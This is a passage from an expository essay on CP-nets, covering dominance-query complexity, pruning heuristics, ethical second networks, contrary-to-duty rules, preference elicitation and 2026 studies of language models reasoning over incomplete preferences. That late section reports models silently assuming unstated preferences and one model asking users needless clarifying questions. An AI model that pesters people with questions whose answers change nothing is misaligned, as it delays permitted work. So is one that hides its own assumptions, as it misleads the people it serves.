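| 7 | X1 | 10011 |
| 8 | X2 | 11011 |
| 9 | X3 | 11111 |

No shorter chain exists, even though the start and the target differ in only three places. X5 has to flip once, which requires X4 to be 0. X4 starts and ends at 1, so it has to flip twice, first when X3 is 1 and then when X3 is 0. X3 starts at 0 and ends at 1, so it flips three times. By the same reasoning, X2 flips twice and X1 once. A line of 101 variables with this pattern needs 2,601 flips. Alanazi and colleagues cite later work that answers queries on trees in linear time, which is possible only if the program answers without writing out the whole chain.

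Polytrees are harder because a variable can have several parents. In the evening-dress network, suppose the start is a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and the target is a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt. Changing either the jacket or the trousers to black is an improving flip. TreeDT may make the wrong flip and change the trousers, which it can never change back. If it changes the jacket instead, the jacket and trousers no longer match, so changing the shirt to white is also an improving flip and reaches the target. A different algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, but with two parents per variable its bound grows with the seventh power of *n*.

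### Why some acyclic networks are hard

A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. It is also NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method. When at most one directed path joins any two variables, dominance queries are in NP, because a chain needs at most *n*² flips and each flip is easy to check.

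To prove that these queries are also NP-complete, Boutilier and colleagues translate 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a dominance query. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the letters in a formula can each be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. A clause is a condition such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true".

For every letter, the CP-net has two switches without parents, one for "true" and one for "false", and each is better on than off. For every clause, it has one switch whose parents are the six switches for the clause's three letters. At the start every switch is off, and in the target every switch is on. A clause switch is better on than off only while one of the clause's letters has exactly one switch on and that switch satisfies the clause. For the clause above, that switch could be *x*'s "true" switch or *y*'s "false" switch.

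Each letter has two switches, and once a switch is on it can't go off again, because on is always better. The first switch to go on fixes the letter's truth value, and once both are on, the letter can no longer help satisfy any clause. So a chain from all off to all on exists exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies every clause.

### What became of the open questions

The complexity of dominance queries in acyclic networks where many paths join the same variables was still an open question in 2004. Even with two-valued variables, a query may need a chain whose length is exponential in *n* if the number of parents is unlimited. A program cannot check a chain that long quickly, so the argument that dominance queries are in NP for the simpler networks does not apply here.

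Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, settled how hard dominance queries are for CP-nets in general by proving that they are PSPACE-complete. This places them among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Checking whether a CP-net is consistent is equally hard. Their proof translates planning problems into CP-nets, so that each action in a plan corresponds to improving flips.

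This result does not settle the acyclic case, because the networks in the proof contain cycles, even when they are consistent. Alanazi and colleagues nevertheless describe it as covering both cyclic and acyclic networks. Half of the variables in the proof's networks also depend on all the others. Full preference tables would be exponentially large, so Goldsmith and colleagues write the preferences as logical rules. They leave open whether the result holds when the number of parents per variable is limited.

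Ten years later, the acyclic question was still open. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) report in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* that nobody had shown whether dominance queries are in NP for acyclic two-valued networks without a polynomial limit on the number of paths, or for variables with more than two values. They also report that the queries are already NP-hard with three parents per variable, half as many as in the 3-SAT construction above.

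The 2008 result also affects choosing from a limited set. Goldsmith and colleagues observe that checking whether any available outcome beats a given one is PSPACE-complete for general CP-nets, even when only two outcomes are available, because the chain between them may pass through unavailable ones. They mention another definition, which allows only chains of available outcomes and makes the check easy. But suppose the kitchen can serve only two dinners, fish with fish soup and red wine or meat with vegetable soup and red wine. Every chain between the two passes through some other dinner, so under this definition neither beats the other, and a program could offer the diner the worst of the eight dinners as a reasonable choice.

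### Dominance testing in practice

These results concern the worst case, and a program can often shorten the search by discarding flips that cannot lead to the target. In one method, *suffix fixing*, the program lists the variables with parents before children. If the last few already have their target values, it does not change them again. In the query from fish, fish soup and red wine to meat, vegetable soup and red wine, it would never change the wine.

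Another rule gives each outcome a penalty. In the dinner network, a main course that is not the preferred one adds 3, a soup that is not the preferred one with that main course adds 2, and a wine that is not the preferred one with that soup adds 1. Every improving flip then lowers the total by at least 1. The program can discard a dinner unless its penalty exceeds the target's by at least the number of variables on which the two differ. The target in this query has a penalty of 2. Changing the main course first gives a dinner with a penalty of 1, so the program discards that dinner immediately. The incomparable pair needs no search, because both dinners have a penalty of 3 and so neither can be preferred to the other.

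In *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets*, Laing, Thwaites and Gosling (2017) developed a similar score, the *rank*, which depends on each variable's place in the network and on how highly its table ranks the chosen value. They compared all three rules, alone and in combination, on 1,000 random queries for each size of network. Rank pruning was by a large margin the fastest single rule, and its running time grew most slowly as they added variables. For two-valued variables, the fastest combination was rank pruning with suffix fixing. Adding penalties meant examining slightly fewer outcomes, but computing the penalties took more time than this saved. With up to five values per variable, using all three rules was fastest.

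These networks were small, with at most ten two-valued variables or eight variables with more values. Laing and colleagues generated them at random instead of collecting them from people. The tests show which rule to prefer, but not whether a query on a product with fifty features would finish in time.

Some programs stop after a fixed number of flips. Laing and colleagues cite experiments on small two-valued networks in which the longest chain for *n* variables had (*n* + 1)²/4 flips, rounded down. For five variables this is nine, the length of the chain above. But some networks need exponentially long chains, so a program that used this formula as its limit would miss some preferences that the CP-net entails.

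Other methods split the query into smaller ones. An algorithm in *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) does this for parts of an acyclic network, and it can sometimes answer no after a single check. But a product configurator has to respond while the customer waits, and *An extended Knowledge Compilation Map* (2021) gives the computation needed to compare alternatives as a reason CP-nets and similar models are difficult to use there.

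A configurator can avoid the search by comparing scores, such as penalties or the utilities of a UCP-net. Domshlak and colleagues construct such scores from an acyclic CP-net, and a program can use them to compare two outcomes in linear time. The scores preserve every preference that the CP-net entails, but they also add preferences between outcomes that the CP-net leaves incomparable.

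## Using CP-nets in systems that serve people

The network in the medical-records project holds the physician's preferences rather than the reader's. The reader's clicks set some of the values, and the physician's tables determine the rest. This suits a patient's file because the physician knows which scan belongs beside which note, and nobody has to ask readers for their preferences. But a reader who always wants the full notes has to open them every time, because opening them does not change the tables.

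Shopping sites come closer to recording the user's own preferences. Boutilier and colleagues mention Active Buyer's Guide, which asked shoppers for ceteris paribus statements about products, but only unconditional ones, and for rough information about how strong those preferences were. *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) lists recommender systems, product specification and combining web services among the uses of CP-nets. Its examples come from research papers, and it names no commercial product that runs on a CP-net. Real CP-nets were so scarce in 2018 that Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues had to test their methods on randomly generated ones in *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (2018).

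### Checking preferences against ethical priorities

Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable proposed using a second CP-net as a check on the first. In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), they argue that the quality of a decision depends on whether it is ethical and respects outside constraints, as well as on what the decision maker prefers. One network holds the person's preferences and the other holds the ethical priorities. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe the procedure:

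1. Measure the distance between the two networks.
2. If it is below a threshold, follow the person's preferences.
3. If not, go down the person's ranking until a decision is close enough to the ethical priorities, by a second threshold.

The priorities can come from many places. Rossi and Mattei's examples include a doctor's dietary advice and speed limits.

The distance is a version of Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. CP-nets leave some pairs incomparable, so Loreggia and colleagues score each pair of outcomes as follows:

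- 0 if both networks order the pair the same way, or neither orders it;
- 1 if they order it in opposite ways;
- a penalty *p*, at least 0.5 and less than 1, if only one of them orders it.

They add up the scores and divide by the number of pairs that at least one network orders, which gives a distance between 0 and 1.

Suppose a doctor wants our diner to eat fish rather than meat but accepts his preferences for soup and wine. The doctor's network is then the dinner network with its first row reversed. The two networks give the same order for the four meat dinners and for the four fish dinners, so they can differ only on the 16 pairs that compare a meat dinner with a fish dinner. They order 14 of these in opposite ways, and each of the other two is incomparable in one network. With *p* = 0.5, each of those two counts as half, so the total is 15 out of 28, a distance of 0.54. If that is over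 the first threshold and the second admits only fish dinners, the program goes down the diner's ranking to fish, vegetable soup and red wine, which both networks rank as the best fish dinner.

With more variables, comparing every pair soon takes too long. Loreggia and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method computes the exact distance, and they offer two approximations that work directly from the tables. The first, O-CPD, turns each network into a complete ranking by the block-by-block construction and finds the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently. It needs one ordering of the variables, parents before children, that suits both networks. The program first adds redundant rows so that each variable has the same parents in both. With *m* variables, every row for variable *X* that differs between the networks then reverses

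$$2^{\,f(X)+(m-1)-|Pa(X)|}$$

pairs, where $f(X)$ is the number of variables after *X* in the ordering and $|Pa(X)|$ is the number of its parents. The doctor's row for the main course reverses 2^(2+2−0) = 16 of the 28 pairs, so O-CPD gives 0.57 where the exact distance is 0.54. Had the doctor instead disagreed only about which wine goes with fish soup, the row would have reversed just 2 pairs.

The second approximation, I-CPD, needs no shared ordering. It counts the pairs that a differing row reverses directly and some of those that follow by transitivity.

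Loreggia and colleagues generated 1,000 networks for each size from two to nine yes-or-no variables. At nine variables, the exact distance took about 33 seconds per pair of networks to compute, and either approximation took 27 milliseconds. They also measured how often each approximation misjudged which of two networks was closer to a third. For networks that share an ordering, O-CPD was wrong about 9% of the time and I-CPD about 13%. They report an average error of at most 10% in the distance itself, but their formula averages signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. The 9% and 13% figures are therefore safer to rely on.

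A bigger worry is that the distance may not measure the right thing. Suppose a shopper describes coats by ten yes-or-no features, none of which affects her preferences over the others. She prefers real fur to fake. The ethical network reverses that preference and matches hers on the other nine features.

| Measure | Distance between the two networks |
|---|---|
| Exact, with *p* = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| I-CPD | 0.10 |
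| O-CPD, with fur first in the ordering | 0.50 |
| O-CPD, with fur last in the ordering | 0.001 |

With no arrows in either network, the variables can be put in any order, and depending on that order, O-CPD for the same pair of networks can be close to zero or a half. The shopper's favourite coat is real fur in every row of the table, yet a program that used I-CPD with a threshold of 0.2 would approve her preferences and recommend it. This is because the distance is an average over all pairs of coats, while an ethical objection is usually to particular coats. Here a program would do better to fix the fur at fake and run the forward sweep, which also takes much less computation.

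A more accurate estimate of the distance would not remove this problem. For *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the exact distance between CP-nets with three to seven variables. The network was faster and more accurate than the best earlier approximation, but the distance it estimates still gives every pair of outcomes the same weight.

### Whether moral rules fit the tables

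The proposal also assumes that moral priorities can be expressed as ceteris paribus preferences. One hard case is a *contrary-to-duty* rule, which applies only after someone has broken another rule. In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) give the example of an imaginary town of cat lovers that forbids dogs. A house with a dog must have a fence, and a house without a dog must not have a fence.

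In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, something is obligatory if it holds in every perfect world. No perfect version of this town has dogs or fences, so the logic cannot express the duty to fence a dog. A CP-net can, because it has more grades than perfect and imperfect. If "dog" is the parent of "fence", the tables give:

no dog, no fence ≻ no dog, fence ≻ dog, fence ≻ dog, no fence

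A fenced dog breaks the town's rules but is better than a loose one. The network has the same structure and side effect as the soup-and-wine example. It entails that a fence with no dog is better than a fenced dog, a ranking the mayor may well agree with but did not enact.

Calegari and colleagues also use CP-nets to distinguish two kinds of permission. The town explicitly lets residents choose whether to have a cat, so the table for cats contains a tie. It has no rule about bobcats, so the table for bobcats is empty and outcomes with a bobcat are incomparable to outcomes without one. A program can then distinguish what the town permits from what it has never considered, and refer the second kind of case to a person.

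CP-nets suit absolute prohibitions less well, because they may leave one serious breach incomparable to two lesser ones. A rule meant to outweigh everything else needs an added statement of importance, or a hard constraint that removes the forbidden outcomes. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) consider hard constraints ideal for Kantian ethics, which sorts actions into permissible, impermissible and obligatory. They match utilitarianism with weighted constraints, whose weights a program can add up. They think CP-nets may suit theories that rank actions without measuring how much better one is than another. They also warn that CP-nets cannot represent every ordering, and that a dominance query may take too long for a machine that must choose between two catastrophes within moments.

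Exceptions are another difficulty. Nobody should climb into a neighbour's garden, except perhaps to put out a fire. To represent this, a CP-net would need "fire" as a parent of "enter the garden". The table for "fire" would be empty, since the program doesn't choose whether there is a fire. This works for one exception, but a CP-net covers only the excuses its designer included as variables, and people recognise good excuses they have never met before.

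### Boutilier's later work on asking questions

Boutilier himself had added numbers to CP-nets by 2001, with UCP-nets. His later research on preference elicitation is largely about which question to ask next. In 2002 he treated an interview as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. In 2004 and 2006 he and his coauthors used *minimax regret*, which favours the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (2024), choose questions by their *expected value of information*, or EVOI:

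$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q\mid h)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid h,q)\,EU(h,q,r)\;-\;EU(h)$$

Here $h$ is the record of questions and answers so far, $q$ is a possible question and $r$ is a possible answer. $EU$ is the person's expected utility from the program's eventual recommendation. A question is worth asking to the extent that its answers would improve that recommendation.

In the dinner example, suppose the kitchen can serve only the two disputed dinners, and the program assigns equal probability to UCP-net scores of 5 and 2.5 for the meat dinner. The fish dinner scores 3 either way. Without asking the diner, the program recommends meat, which has an expected score of 3.75. If it asks, it can recommend meat in the first case and fish in the second, for an expected score of 4, so the question is worth 0.25. If the kitchen can serve all eight dinners, the same dinner is best in both cases and the question is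 worth nothing, even though the program's uncertainty about the diner is the same.

Programs usually calculate EVOI from an explicit probability model of the user. Martin and colleagues instead train neural networks on records of past sessions. One network predicts how a user will answer a question such as "Do you like science fiction movies?" and another predicts how much the user will like the final recommendation. The method also uses tree search to look several questions ahead. Martin and colleagues report significantly better recommendations than standard methods on several tasks.

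Martin and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the explicit probability model. Its usual assumptions are too restrictive, for example for a user with several unrelated interests, and updating it exactly is intractable. Neither objection applies to CP-nets. The setting is also different, since Martin and colleagues are concerned with films and music, where a service makes many low-stakes recommendations and can learn about one user from others. They contrast this with single, weightier decisions, for which people will tolerate a longer interview.

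By 2025 Boutilier was working on questions asked by language models. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start from a written profile of someone's taste in films. A large model sorts the items in the profile from general to specific and writes a question for each. The researchers then delete the items one at a time, starting with the most specific, and train a smaller model to look at what remains and ask the question that would restore the next item. The trained model asks about genre before directors. An interviewer filling in a CP-net would also ask about a parent variable before its child, but here the order comes from the large model's ranking, and nobody has to draw the arrows that show which preferences depend on which.

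Montazeralghaem and colleagues found that the training helped the model reconstruct profiles. This goal differs from EVOI's, since a question can fill a gap in a profile without changing the recommendation. The users were simulated by language models, each answering from a profile that another model had written from film ratings. Boutilier's later work gives a reason for caution about simulated users. *ConvApparel*, one of his 2026 papers on the Google Research page, describes a "critical realism gap" in such users and presents a set of human shopping conversations for measuring it. *Controllable User Simulation* reports that fixing a simulated user's traits for a whole conversation distorts the conversations and makes them less varied.

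### Language models with incomplete preferences

If an assistant stores a person's preferences as text, a language model has to work out what follows from them. Two studies from 2026 test this kind of reasoning by giving models rankings and comparisons. Neither study tests CP-nets, because the models were given no preference tables.

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models stated preferences and asked questions that those preferences didn't always settle. For example, if a person ranks four items *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* from best to worst, the ranking doesn't determine whether they prefer the bundle {*a*, *d*} to {*b*, *c*}, since the first bundle has both the best item and the worst. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained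 twenty. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Given the two incomparable dinners, a model with the same habit would presumably pick the one with meat without telling the diner that his statements left the choice open.

Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models a list of comparisons and asked whether one item was preferred to another. As in a dominance query, the answer depends on finding a chain, here one of comparisons linking the two items. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer when there was no chain, sometimes by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B instead stopped searching early and declared items incomparable when a chain existed. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini, but Claude then chose it even when the answer was determined.

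These models are from 2025. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, on 4,320 tasks such as choosing a flat for a group or scheduling a meeting. The model had to act when some choice was acceptable whatever the missing information turned out to be, ask for that information when the right choice depended on it, and propose relaxing a constraint when no choice was possible. The rule for acting is close to requiring that the expected value of information (EVOI) be zero.

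GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of the tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in tasks where it should have acted without asking. Those tasks made up half the total, so it erred in about 14% of them and in under 1% of the rest. An assistant like this rarely acts when it should ask, but it sometimes asks people questions whose answers make no difference.

Much of the pestering seems to come from the instructions. Li and colleagues built another 540 pairs of closely matched tasks, in which one task called for action and the other did not. GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 76.67% of the pairs under the original instructions and in 98.33% when the prompt specified what an answer had to contain. The preference tasks in the main test were also simple. Each had one missing comparison, which left only two possible rankings, while a person's real preferences have many more gaps.

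### Free text and fixed variables

Language models make it possible to represent preferences without variables. A profile in the study by Montazeralghaem and colleagues mentions silly, campy humour, heroism, epic scope and a "limited interest" in animated musicals. To turn this profile into a CP-net, someone would have to decide in advance that campiness is a variable and list its possible values. The CP-net could lose much of what the person meant, and it would certainly lose anything that nobody had thought to make a variable. People can also add to a text profile at any time, whereas adding a parent variable to a CP-net can double the size of a preference table.

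A defender of CP-nets can answer that a text profile is easy to write, but its implications are often unclear. For example, a profile that mentions a limited interest in animated musicals doesn't settle whether to rule out one by a favourite director. The results of Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a model may silently apply a rule of its own in such cases. With a CP-net, a program can determine that the question is open, and the person can find and correct the row behind a bad recommendation.

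A language model could also draft a CP-net's tables from a conversation, the person could check the rows that matter, and an ordinary program could do the sweeps and comparisons. This seems to me the most promising use of CP-nets in an assistant, but its success depends on how faithfully the model translates the conversation, which the two 2026 studies do not measure.

### Preferences and welfare

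A perfectly accurate CP-net can still lead to bad advice. Suppose the diner has a heart condition he doesn't know about. The sweep finds the dinner he wants most, even if it is bad for his heart. People also want things out of habit, or because they have never had the chance to have anything better, and a table records these preferences like any others.

A CP-net can hold whichever preferences its author puts in. An interviewer can tell a diner about his heart health before asking what he would like to eat. If he still prefers meat, the doctor's priorities can go into a second network, as Loreggia and his coauthors propose. What the program does when the two networks conflict then matters a great deal. Rossi and Mattei write that it should "suggest (or enforce)" an alternative. A suggestion leaves the diner free to order steak, while enforcement overrides his choice for his own good, and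 the distance between the two networks, however large, cannot justify that. Rossi and Mattei leave open who should decide on the ethical principles.

The second network could also represent the diner's own preferences. Loreggia and colleagues draw on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that people can rank their own preference rankings. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and wish that he did not. They have a moral code in mind for the second network, but a person could write one network for what he wants and another for what he would like to want. That would answer the charge of paternalism. Neither network would contain a preference between the two, so someone would still have to choose which one to follow at dinner.
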